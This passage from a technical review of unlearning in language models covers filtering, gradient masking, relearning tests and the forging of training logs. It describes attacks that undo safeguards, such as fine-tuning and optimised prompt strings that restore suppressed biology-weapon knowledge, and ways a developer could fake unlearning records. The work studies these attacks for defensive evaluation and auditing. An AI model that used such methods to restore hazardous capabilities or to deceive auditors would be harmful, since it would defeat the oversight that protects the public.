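Other teams have compared model sizes without relearning tests, and their results conflict. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on the material and then unlearned it. Larger models had memorised more, especially word for word. After unlearning, forgetting scores were about the same at every size, and larger models kept more of their other abilities, as the optimistic guess predicts. Their method stops once the forgotten tokens no longer dominate the alternatives, which would tend to even out the forgetting scores. But SimNPO, a variant of negative preference optimisation without such a rule, gave the same pattern.

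*Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports roughly the reverse for another set of Qwen models. General ability stayed stable at every size, and larger models retained the unwanted information "more stubbornly". The difference may lie in what the models had to forget. The paper's targets included Stephen King, who appears very often in pretraining data, while Di Gennaro and colleagues unlearned information they had recently taught their models. Krishnan and colleagues' findings on frequency, and the earlier evidence that fine-tuned facts are easier to unlearn, both suggest that King would be harder to forget.

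In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025), the effect of model size on recovery depended on both the subject and the unlearning method. Larger models recovered less of what they had unlearned about Harry Potter under both methods tested, with correlations between size and recovery of −0.92 and −0.96. For facts about politicians, one of the methods gave the opposite result, with a correlation of +0.87, and the Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights recovered the most. That method had barely suppressed the model's knowledge of politicians, lowering its score from 55.5% to 50.6%, whereas gradient ascent with a retain term lowered it to 29.4%.

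### The largest models tested

Relearning has been measured against filtered models across a range of sizes only up to 1.8 billion weights. Rathi and Radford cite a comparison at a single size, 6.9 billion, in which O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained on filtered data withstood about ten times more fine-tuning than one given safeguards later. Post-hoc methods have been tested on slightly larger models, but without filtered counterparts. *RepSelect* (2026) ran relearning attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has about 16 billion weights but uses only some of them for each token. On all three, earlier methods for unlearning a harmful tendency looked effective at first, but a single pass of relearning almost completely reversed their effects. The three models come from different developers and have different designs, so they are a poor test of how size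 affects relearning.

Kimi K2 has more than 500 times as many weights as the largest model in Rathi and Radford's series, whose sizes span only a factor of 30. Extending a trend that far would be a guess even if the trend were clean, and this one comes from a single method, RMU, with fixed settings. RMU results also can't help decide between Lee's view and the case for better objectives, because both imply that RMU will fail. Nobody has tested filtered updates, selective pruning or UNDO across a series of model sizes with an oracle at each size.

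The relearning tests are also an imperfect measure of recovered knowledge. Both size series measure how long a filtered model takes to match the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed papers. In Glarou and Jaggi's runs, filtered models that had done so were still much worse than the unfiltered model at medical exam questions, so part of what they had learned was probably the style of a PubMed paper. Medicine is also much broader than one dangerous technique, and no model in either series is capable enough to have learned such a technique.

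Filtering could also become less effective above some model size. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility of a U-shaped trend, in which very capable models learn a subject from the few examples that slip past the filter, or from material in the prompt. An oracle at that scale might then relearn almost as quickly as an unlearned model, which would close the gap between suppression and removal even if unlearning methods had not improved.

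## Interventions during pretraining: filtering, localisation and suppression

A developer who controls pretraining can try to keep a model from acquiring unwanted knowledge. They can leave the material out of the corpus, or train the model on it but confine what it learns to a few weights and then delete those weights. They can also train against the subject at intervals during ordinary pretraining.

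### Leaving the material out

The comparison at 6.9 billion weights that Rathi and Radford cite comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The team pretrained several models of that size, some on ordinary text and some on text with material related to biological weapons removed. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web pages, then on 50 billion more in a final phase with extra scientific papers and question-and-answer text. The team repeated a little of the filtered text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

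The filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from about 15,000 papers on the topics that WMDP's biology questions cover. Documents with fewer than two of these terms pass without further checks, as more than 90% did. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of those it flagged were relevant. The second stage is a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, which reads the flagged documents and lets some through.

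The strong filter used only the blocklist and dropped every document it flagged. The weak filter did the same for the web pages, but in the final phase it dropped a flagged document only if the classifier also flagged it. Most of the documents the filters removed from the final phase were scientific papers, typically in biomedicine, public health or virology. The weak filter also removed a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, the Wikipedia page of a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code.

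O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. Before using the benchmark to measure the effect, they therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second test, the model gave a probability to each candidate answer without seeing the others, and the answer with the highest length-adjusted probability counted as its choice. Guessing scores 25% on both tests.

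| Filter | Removed from web pages | Removed from final phase | Multiple choice | Options unseen | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong | 8.4% | 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak | 8.4% | 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

When the filtered models couldn't see the answer options, they scored at about the level of guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models can still exploit patterns in multiple-choice questions after the clean-up, which is plausible given the result without answer options. They also checked whether the filtered models had seen too few exam questions. Extra training on about 99,000 harmless ones raised the scores of the filtered and unfiltered models by about two points each, so the gap remained.

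Building the two-stage filter and running it on the whole corpus took 0.83% as much compute as training the model. MMLU accuracy fell by less than two points with the strong filter and hardly at all with the weak one.

### Filtering compared with circuit breaking

Filtering was compared with two post-hoc safeguards applied to the unfiltered model, circuit breaking alone and circuit breaking with latent adversarial training. When an attacker could only write prompts, neither approach was clearly better. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions and when the prompt included 16 solved examples. Filtering did slightly better when the answer options were not shown and, on average, against text that an automated search had optimised to elicit answers.

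O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, on papers that included those used to write the WMDP questions. The longest run in the earlier studies they list was 3,000 steps. The filtered models resisted for the whole run, while earlier safeguards had generally failed within a few hundred steps. They estimate the advantage at more than a factor of ten. The reported curves average four runs, two that changed every weight and two that trained adapters, so they do not show how much knowledge the most successful run recovered.

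Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text that contained nothing about biological weapons quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own documents could therefore remove a post-hoc safeguard by accident.

These results show that filtering outperforms circuit breaking, but not that it outperforms post-hoc unlearning in general. Sondej and Yang also found circuit breaking easy to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR because it takes a lot of compute and is hard to tune, and because other groups had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model. They also didn't test RMU, gradient difference or the filtered updates that have since held up best among low-compute methods. They discuss distillation only as related work, although it is the only post-hoc approach that has matched an oracle's relearning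 speed. Nobody appears to have compared a distilled model with a filtered one at this size.

Filtering also does not stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt, but circuit breaking partly does. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked models each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. Given the abstract, filtered models answered about as well as unfiltered ones, although they lacked the facts themselves. Models with circuit breaking did poorly even with the abstract, because the method disrupts how they process the subject as well as their recall of it. Combining filtering and circuit breaking gave the broadest protection, but no model withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied.

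How much this matters depends on what an attacker can find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can look up a dangerous document could usually read it without a model's help. That is a fair reply when the attacker needs a single fact, but it is weaker when a capable model can combine many documents and explain them to a beginner. Experiments on a 6.9-billion-weight model without instruction training could not show whether a model would give an attacker this kind of help.

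O'Brien and colleagues tried to go further by teaching the model falsehoods. They had another model rewrite the papers with wrong facts and mixed the altered papers into the final phase of training. On one measure, the filtered models then learned slightly more slowly from fine-tuning, but on most tests the false documents had no effect or raised the score. The team suspects the altered papers made the model more familiar with the vocabulary, which helps with guessing.

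### Confining a subject to weights that can be deleted

If a filter misses a document on the unwanted subject, the model learns as much from it as it would have without a filter, and widening the filter to catch more of these documents also removes useful text. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) introduced a method meant to address this problem. It reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, steers learning about that subject into that part, and deletes the part after pretraining.

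In the largest test in that paper, the team trained a model with 0.7 billion weights so that whatever it learned from 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "RNA", went to 80 reserved units in each of its first eight layers. After they deleted those units and retrained the model on virology text, its loss was 0.182 higher on WMDP's biology papers and 0.032 higher on general educational text. The increase on the biology papers extended well beyond the 20 tokens, but both increases are small.

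Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method as selective gradient masking. Wybitul and colleagues used a technique of this kind to vary how much biology overlapped with other subjects. Divide the weights into a reserved part $\theta_F$ and the rest, $\theta_R$. Shilov and colleagues also divide the training text into three groups: text that a classifier confidently labels as the unwanted subject, text that it confidently labels as something else, and everything in between. On text about the unwanted subject, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change:

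$$\Delta\theta_F = -\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_F}, \qquad \Delta\theta_R = 0$$

On text confidently classified as being about something else, training sets $\theta_F$ to zero for that step, so the remaining weights learn to predict that text without it. Training proceeds normally on text whose classification is uncertain. After training, the developer permanently sets $\theta_F$ to zero.

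The method could outperform a filter on the uncertain text. Once the reserved weights respond to the subject, new text about it may mostly refine them, even if it is unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a 64-million-weight model on simple stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. Unlabelled Spanish text did mainly update the reserved weights, relative to their size. But the shared weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so the size of the updates doesn't fully explain why so little Spanish remained after deletion.

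They measured what did remain as leakage. In one run, the labels missed 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

For a filter that misses the same documents, leakage is 1 by definition. The method's leakage also fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights. But these figures may understate its leakage. Deleting weights can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to Spanish words even when it retains some knowledge of them, which raises the loss without removing much. Shilov and colleagues correct for this elsewhere by adjusting the model's output scores before measuring loss, but not in the leakage calculation.

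Their relearning test is better evidence. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove, then fine-tuned it on an equal mix of biology and other articles until its biology loss matched that of an ordinary model.

| Treatment | Steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU after pretraining | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
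| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The masked model took as long to relearn as a model that had never read the labelled articles. This counts as removal on the definition used here, as far as a test against an imperfectly filtered model can show. Part of the resistance might have come from general damage, because the masked model was a little worse than the filtered ones on other subjects. To check, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned an undertrained filtered model whose general loss matched the masked model's, and late in the run the two relearned at about the same pace. The method therefore resisted relearning as well as filtering did in this test, but no better. Its advantage was that the masked model did better on medicine and chemistry than the strictly filtered model, and it was worse at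 biology than either filtered model.

Masking took about 5% more compute to reach the same general ability. Like the filtered models, a masked model could probably still use information in its prompt. The largest model tested had only 254 million weights, and the target subject made up 3.7% of the corpus, far more than any dangerous technique would.

### Training against a subject during pretraining

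Filtering and masking aim to match a model that never learned the subject. Glarou and Jaggi asked whether a model can be made harder to teach the subject than one that never learned it. They removed the most medical documents from their corpus, up to 20% of all tokens, and set aside the most clearly medical of these as negative examples. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining on the rest, they took one step of gradient ascent on those examples, at five times the current learning rate (three times in the largest model). They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed papers until it matched the unfiltered model's loss, as in their RMU comparison.

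| Weights | Tokens to recover, filtering alone | Tokens to recover, filtering and ascent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3.05 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4.07 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 13.53 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20.36 |

Glarou and Jaggi compared seven objectives at the smallest size, including maximum entropy and distillation from a weaker model, and gradient ascent gave the best balance between resistance and general ability. Ordinary pretraining between the ascent steps probably acts as a retain term. The ascent steps increase compute by about 2% and memory use by a third to a half.

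The experiment also separates the effect of the objective from the effect of when a developer applies it. On a model with 521 million weights, Glarou and Jaggi ran gradient ascent on the same medical documents after pretraining had finished, with a retain term in place of the interleaved training. This raised the relearning requirement by a factor of only 1.06, compared with 13.53 during pretraining, and did slightly more damage to general ability. Since the same objective worked much better during pretraining, it is unlikely to be the only cause of the weak post-hoc result.

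This seems to support Lee only in part. Lee's argument implies that an objective should work much better while the shared structure is still forming. But with the same number of ascent steps, models were harder to retrain when ascent began 60% of the way through pretraining than when it began at the start (a ratio of 16.0 against 13.5 at 521 million weights). If catching the structure early were what mattered, the later start should have worked less well. An early start did preserve other abilities better in the larger models.

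Another explanation is that the interleaved version had far more training on retained text to repair the damage after each ascent step. If so, compute is the important variable, as Lee also expects. Continuing to pretrain a finished, unfiltered model for a long time, with ascent steps mixed in, would help separate the effects of timing and compute. The closest test so far used a model with 113 million weights and began ascent after the model had spent 60% of its training on unfiltered text. Ascent slowed relearning there too, but the trade-off with general ability was much worse than with filtering.

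In another of their tests, poor performance did not imply resistance to relearning. When the optimiser used one set of running averages of past gradients for both pretraining and ascent, the finished model seemed to have far less medical knowledge, but nearly all of the difference vanished within a few fine-tuning steps. Sharing the averages also did far more harm to the model's knowledge of biology. Keeping two separate sets had a smaller effect that lasted longer.

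Missing knowledge alone can't explain why a model relearns 20 times more slowly than a filtered one, since the filtered model lacks the knowledge too. Ascent must have made medicine harder to learn. That may suit a developer who wants to block a weapons subject, but when the target is medicine, it would also hinder a hospital trying to adapt the model. Even the most resistant model still recovered after only about 50 steps, using 0.01% as many tokens as its pretraining.

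### Why 0.10 million and 300 million tokens can both be right

Two studies filtered documents out of the pretraining data and then fine-tuned the resulting models on scientific papers. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model, which has 1.03 billion weights, caught up with its unfiltered counterpart after 0.10 million tokens, or two or three steps. O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models resisted 305 million tokens, about 3,000 times as many.

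The two studies probably differ most in what they counted as recovery. Glarou and Jaggi counted their filtered model as recovered once it predicted PubMed papers as well as the unfiltered model did, and its loss on them was only 0.21 higher before any fine-tuning. A model pretrained on web pages can close a gap like that largely by learning the papers' style. At the three model sizes Glarou and Jaggi checked, the filtered models were no better at medical questions when they reached the threshold than before fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues judged recovery by question answering, and by that standard these models had not started to recover.

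The Wikipedia experiment fits this explanation, even though it also used loss as the threshold. Its filtered models needed 85 to 92 million tokens to recover, nearly a thousand times as many as Glarou and Jaggi's. The Wikipedia models had trained only on Wikipedia, so they had already learned the style of the articles and could improve only by learning biology. The corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so recovery took roughly two-thirds as much biology as the ordinary model had read.

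The subjects differ too. Glarou and Jaggi withheld medical text, but a model can pick up much of the vocabulary and background of medicine from the biology text left in the corpus. WMDP's questions often depend on the result of one experiment, which a model can hardly infer from general reading.

Model size explains less of the gap. Glarou and Jaggi's larger filtered models needed slightly fewer fine-tuning tokens than their smaller ones, so size alone gives no reason to expect greater resistance at 6.9 billion weights. However, the 6.9-billion-weight model was pretrained on about 27 times as much text. If fine-tuning should be measured as a share of pretraining, the gap shrinks from about 3,000-fold to about 110-fold.

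The strength of the fine-tuning is harder to assess. Glarou and Jaggi searched over learning rates for every model and kept the fastest. O'Brien and colleagues say they tuned their attacks, but they report the long runs at only one learning rate and accept that other attacks might succeed. Testing one rate may mislead, because in Rosati and colleagues' test of TAR, the defence held only at the lowest rate. The 300-million-token figure is therefore best read as the length of one demanding test, and the 0.10-million-token figure as the amount of training needed to learn to imitate a kind of document.

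Ratios within a study are easier to compare across studies than token counts. In the Wikipedia experiment, filtered models needed about seven times as many tokens as the RMU model. O'Brien and colleagues report a ratio of more than ten over circuit breaking. Rathi and Radford found a ratio of only 1.5 for document filtering over RMU, and a higher one for filtering individual tokens. Filtering did better in all three comparisons, by a margin that depended heavily on the test.

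### When filtering is the better choice

Developers about to pretrain a model and publish its weights have a strong case for filtering, whether post-hoc unlearning removes knowledge or only suppresses it. Filtering takes under 1% of the compute, its effects survive harmless fine-tuning, and developers can still add a safeguard after training. Even a much better unlearning objective would have to remove knowledge that filtering could have kept out with little compute.

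O'Brien and colleagues caution that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run thousands at little extra cost, so the number of steps is a poor measure of protection. They expect good data to be harder to get than compute, since the WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to assemble and cover only harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. That is a reasonable guess, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how the quality of such a collection affects what a model learns from it.

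Developers can only filter out a subject they have identified in advance. The biology filter relied on a collection of papers assembled by experts, and few other hazards have one. Filtering also works better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's 1.7-billion-parameter model, which was pretrained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. It resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than an unfiltered model, and was more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. They suggest that models learn exact facts from a small number of documents, while a tendency to be rude or to help with a crime can emerge from almost any text.

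Filtering can also remove knowledge that legitimate users need. The weak filter removed papers on Crohn's disease and on hepatitis B patients, which doctors might want a model to know. O'Brien and colleagues propose that a company with a closed-weight model could give trusted users a database of the missing documents, since the filtered model can still use text supplied to it. Selective gradient masking is another way to serve these users, because one training run yields both a full model and, after deletion, a restricted one. Shilov and colleagues argue that this may serve specialists better than filtering and then fine-tuning on the missing subject, since some evidence suggests that models learn a subject better in pretraining than afterwards.

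These pretraining methods don't help with a model that already exists. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 15,600 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised processor) for each 6.9-billion-weight model, and their contract for all the pretraining runs came to $476,000. A company can afford to retrain a model of that size, but a frontier model takes vastly more compute. A developer who discovers a dangerous ability after pretraining can retrain on filtered text, distil the model into fresh weights with a similar amount of compute, or rely on a post-hoc method that someone may reverse. Masking helps only if the developer reserved weights for the right subject beforehand. If a better objective could remove pretrained knowledge with little compute, developers could wait to choose the subject until testers had seen what the finished model can do.

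## What the finished weights can and cannot prove

When a developer publishes a model and says it lacks some knowledge, outsiders usually have only the weights to go on. They can prompt the model, fine-tune it and compare it with others, but they did not see how it was trained. Privacy researchers have found that weights can prove little about whether a single record was used. Work on tamper resistance has reached a similarly discouraging conclusion about whether a model that lacks some knowledge will be slow to learn it.

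### One set of weights, two histories

Researchers have often defined unlearning as reaching weights that training without the deleted record could have produced. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that this definition fails because training with the record can produce the same weights.

They compare training to building a castle from Lego bricks borrowed from friends. Suppose one friend wants a brick back, and another friend has lent an identical brick that is still unused. The builder can return the unused brick without changing the castle, and nobody could tell by looking at the castle which friend's brick is in it.

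In a neural network, the bricks are steps of gradient descent. Each step uses a batch of $b$ examples and changes the weights by the average of their gradients:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \frac{1}{b} \sum_{i=1}^{b} \nabla \ell(\theta_t; x_i)$$

Each training step updates the weights using only the batch's average gradient. For a given weight, a batch of two examples with gradients of 1 and 3 has the same effect as one with gradients of 0 and 4. A training log lists the batches and the weights after each step, so a dishonest developer could replace every logged batch that contained the deleted record with a batch that doesn't contain it but has nearly the same average gradient. The log would then show a run that never used the record but ended at the original weights. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

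Large batches make near-matches common, because averages over many examples cluster around the overall mean. If the gradients have total variance $\sigma^2$, the chance that a batch's average lies $\epsilon$ or more from the mean is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\epsilon^2}$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, a batch of 10,000 examples strays 0.1 or more from the expected value at most 1% of the time, so two such batches almost always agree to within 0.2. Thudi and colleagues use this to prove that, for any error a verifier tolerates, some datasets can be forged using a completely different dataset.

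They also tried it on a small classifier of handwritten digits. With suitably large batches, replacing the training steps that used a given image gave weights within about $10^{-6}$ of the originals. When they drew replacements from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the error stayed below $10^{-4}$.

They conclude that a claim of unlearning can only be about the procedure the developer used, which an outside auditor must be able to check. This follows if the definition requires only that the weights *could* have come from training without the record. An honest run draws its batches at random and would almost never draw the forger's, so one could instead ask how *likely* the weights are without the record, but that is already a question about a procedure. So is whether the final weights would have been different had the fact been different, which is Deeb and Roger's strict definition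 and can't be determined from one set of weights. Rosati and colleagues, in the October 2026 paper that supplied the example with two weights, make the same point about the information that weights share with a dataset. This information is a property of the random process that produced the weights, so it isn't defined for a single model.

### Catching a forged log

Later work found forging harder than the first experiments suggested. Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, gave conditions under which no other set of examples could have produced a given training step. A verifier can check these conditions quickly. Every checkpoint the team sampled met them, including some that the earlier method had classed as forgeable. The results differ because Baluta and colleagues require an exact match. They argue that computer arithmetic is deterministic,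 so someone with the original random seeds, software and hardware should reproduce each step with no error.

Verifiers rarely have the original hardware, so *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) examined how much honest repetitions differ and whether a forgery's error could fall within that difference. The researchers trained four networks with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights. At standard precision, honest repetitions on the same hardware differed by at most about $10^{-6}$, and by only about $10^{-8}$ for a digit classifier like the one Thudi and colleagues used. Forgeries that replaced a whole batch had errors at least 10,000 times larger than the honest ones. With bfloat16, a low-precision number format that developers often use for large language models, the forgeries' errors were still 100 times larger.

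Replacing a single example was easier to hide. The error varied with the example and the stage of training, and in bfloat16 it was sometimes no larger than the error in an honest log. Choosing a threshold is also hard. A verifier whose own repetitions differ by $10^{-8}$ might set the limit there and reject an honest log from another type of processor, for which Suliman and colleagues saw differences of up to $10^{-6}$. Their largest network is tiny compared with a language model, so it is unknown how these errors compare at that scale.

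Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, approached the question through geometry. They prove that the set of data points whose gradient matches a target to within $\epsilon$ has a volume that shrinks in proportion to

$$\epsilon^{(d-r)/2}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions of a data point and $r$ is a smaller number that depends on the model. If $d - r$ is 20, a tolerance of 0.01 gives $10^{-20}$, up to a constant. Someone who draws data at random will therefore almost never hit a match, and a forger has to use unusual data that an auditor could spot with statistical tests. That result is strongest when the tolerance is very small, and whether practical tolerances are small enough depends on constants that the theorem leaves open.

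All three replies make a log harder to fake, but an auditor still needs a log. They also assume that the cheating happens inside the steps. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers a provider who retrains without the deleted records but chooses the remaining data so that the new model keeps much of what it learned from them. Every step in that log is genuine, so even requiring zero error doesn't catch the cheating. The method also defeated the other common check, in which people plant marked examples in their data, request deletion, and see whether the model still reacts to the marks.

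In response, *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes having providers prove cryptographically that they drew the batches at random. A random draw can still include near-copies of a deleted record, so providers would also have to flag remaining examples whose effect on the weights is suspiciously similar to that record's. This is a step toward verifying the procedure itself, as Thudi and colleagues recommended.

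### From one record to a capability

These results concern single records or small sets of them. Forging is less of a worry for a capability, because capabilities come from many documents. Forging is easiest when only one example in a large batch needs replacing, and Suliman and colleagues found that the error grows quickly with the fraction replaced. O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed 8.4% of web pages, so a random batch of 1,000 pages from the unfiltered corpus would contain about 84 of the removed pages, and practically every batch in the log would need changing.

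The replacements would also have to push the weights in the same direction as the removed papers. If the remaining text can do that, an honest training run on it might produce the capability too. For a capability, then, a successful forgery would mostly be a sign that the filter had missed relevant text.

Deletion requests and safety testing call for different evidence. A model can breach a deletion request without ever revealing anything, whereas safety testing concerns what the model can do now or after some fine-tuning. Finished weights can prove that a capability is present, because a model that reliably answers the dangerous questions has the knowledge, whatever its log records. They can't prove absence in the same way, because a model may fail a test for reasons other than lacking the knowledge.

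A claim that a model lacks certain knowledge needs evidence of how the model was trained. If a developer says it filtered the corpus, the weights alone don't confirm it. Auditors would need access to the corpus and the training log. They could then recompute a random sample of training steps with a small fraction of the compute used for training, but a developer with a proprietary corpus may not want to share it with them.

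### What a relearning test can establish

Since outsiders seldom have the log or the original data, they test the weights. A relearning test measures $\tau(\theta; A)$, the number of steps that a learner $A$ needs to bring the knowledge back, starting from weights $\theta$. What matters for tamper resistance is the fastest learner available to an attacker,

$$\tau_{\min}(\theta) = \min_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \tau(\theta; A)$$

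where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of learners within the attacker's means. A tester tries a few members of this set and reports the smallest result. The true minimum can't be larger than that, but it can be much smaller. A single fast recovery therefore settles that the model is easy to restore, while slow recovery holds only for the learners that the tester tried. TAR, which held only at the lowest learning rate, is a clear example.

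Testing for removal means comparing the unlearned model with an oracle, so it involves two of these minimums. If the unlearned model recovers the knowledge much faster than the oracle learns it, its weights probably kept some of it. But this inference requires equally strong attacks on both models, because a poorly chosen learning rate can make the oracle seem slow to learn. Without an oracle, testers use proxies, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* notes that these do not verify true removal.

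A model may also relearn at the oracle's pace and still contain the knowledge. Rosati and colleagues give an example with a single weight, $\theta$, that starts at zero. One training example has the answer $Y$, which is either 1 or −1, and every other example has the answer 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step on $Y$ moves the weight to $0.1Y$, and each later step on a 0 multiplies it by 0.9. After 99 such steps the weight is about $0.000003Y$, which is nearly useless as a prediction. But its sign is still the sign of $Y$, so no information about $Y$ has been lost.

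Suppose that someone fine-tunes this model on $Y$, again with a learning rate of 0.1. The model needs 22 steps to cut its squared-error loss from 0.5 to 0.005, the same as a model that was never trained on $Y$. A model whose most recent training was on $Y$ needs 21. Under the relearning test, this model would count as a case of removal, although anyone who knows how it was trained can read the answer off its weight. Real weights are harder to read, but the example shows why Deeb and Roger's definition is stricter than any test of relearning speed. A good result on a relearning test is therefore evidence only about fine-tuning, not about other ways of getting knowledge out of weights.

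### When the test supplies the answers

Fast recovery can also mislead if the fine-tuning itself teaches the model what it then appears to remember. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, using Phi-1.5, a small model released before their benchmark was written. The benchmark has 2,000 multiple-choice questions about 200 invented authors, ten for each, so the model couldn't have known any of the answers. After they fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, its accuracy on others rose significantly. Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to patterns in the benchmark that hold for every author. But unless the split kept authors apart, some of the gain may have come from training and testing on questions about the same authors.

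An oracle would pick up the same patterns. A tester without an oracle can limit what the fine-tuning teaches. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model unlearned with RMU scored 29.9% on WMDP's biology questions, then 62.4% after fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five harmless examples can't contain the answers to more than 400 additional questions, so almost all of that knowledge must have been in the weights.

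Prompts can carry information too. In another earlier experiment, an automated search found a string of 100 tokens that raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% when placed before each question. Feng and colleagues compare how much such a string can hold with how much the answers require:

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}, \qquad 1{,}300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1{,}430 \text{ bits}$$

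The string is therefore long enough to hold the answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions. That is weak evidence that it did hold them, because the search used fewer than ten questions and could not have copied the other answers from those. In a more direct follow-up, they trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, then used that model to search for a string. Placing this string before the questions raised the ordinary Llama model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have passed on some of the memorised answers, or it may only have made the ordinary model better at showing what it already knew, as a string found without the memorising model might have done.

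Their results on question format are harder to dismiss. A multiple-choice question can be scored by which letter or which answer text the model gives the highest probability. After fine-tuning, unlearned models largely regained their original accuracy when scored by letter but not when scored by text, especially with negative preference optimisation as the unlearning method. The automated string gave 53.9% accuracy when scored by letter and only 26.3% when the model had to write out the answer. Relearning also took fewer examples when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the unlearning data.

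Feng and colleagues measured how short a string could make a model produce the right answer in each format. They tested models unlearned with RMU or negative preference optimisation, as well as the untouched model. Even the ranking of methods changed with the format. Compared with the untouched model, negative preference optimisation made answers easier to extract when the model had to write them, but harder to extract in the other two formats.

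Feng and colleagues recommend that testers declare an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a test may add, and report results across several formats. They also suggest using tests for memorised text as a minimum standard, since a model that still has a passage memorised has clearly not unlearned it. An oracle makes the injection budget less urgent, but testers still need several formats, because an unlearned model could match the oracle on letters and recover much faster in free text. Feng and colleagues tested two unlearning methods on small or medium-sized models, which is enough to show that the problems exist but not how common they are.

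### No information, but fast recovery

Rosati and colleagues prove that even if a developer could show that a model contains no information about the unwanted task, this would not guarantee slow recovery.

Their counterexample has one weight, $a$, and outputs $aX$, where $X$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The right answer is $Y = X$, and the developer releases the model with $a = 0$. It outputs 0 for every input, so its output shares no information with the answer. An attacker who trains it on any examples of the task faces the loss

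$$L(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2, \qquad L'(0) = -1$$

One step of size 1 moves $a$ from 0 to 1, and the model is then right every time. One step still recovers the task if the model has other weights for useful tasks and the developer trained those only on safe data. Before that step, the whole set of weights is independent of the harmful data, as it would be after perfect filtering.

The attack is fast because the input $X$ already contains everything the task needs, and the weight only has to pass it to the output. In the larger version of the proof, a model computes $W\phi(x) + b$, where $\phi(x)$ is a list of features from a frozen pretrained network. Setting $W$ to zero and $b$ to a constant removes all information about the input from the output. But the output still changes exactly as much as before for any given change in $W$, so the features are just as useful for relearning.

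Removal is still meaningful. The model with $a = 0$ never learned the task, so it is an oracle even if it can learn the task in one step. The proof shows that removal and tamper resistance are different properties. A model that lacks the knowledge but has the prerequisites may learn it almost at once, and a very capable model has more prerequisites than a small one. Developers who want to promise resistance need evidence about how fast the model learns, as well as what its weights contain.

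Speed also depends on how the weights express a function. Take a model that multiplies its input by two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$. Multiplying the first by 8 and dividing the second by 8 leaves every output the same. But plain gradient descent now moves $w_2$ 64 times as far per step, measured in the original units, and moves $w_1$ only a sixty-fourth as far. In general, a rewriting by a factor $\alpha$ changes the effective learning rates to

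$$\frac{\eta}{\alpha^2} \text{ for } w_1, \qquad \eta\,\alpha^2 \text{ for } w_2$$

Large networks also have rewritings that leave their outputs unchanged. Because information content is the same for all of them, a guarantee that depends only on information has to hold for the fastest one, so if $B$ is the guaranteed number of steps,

$$B \le \min_{g}\, \tau(T_g\theta; A)$$

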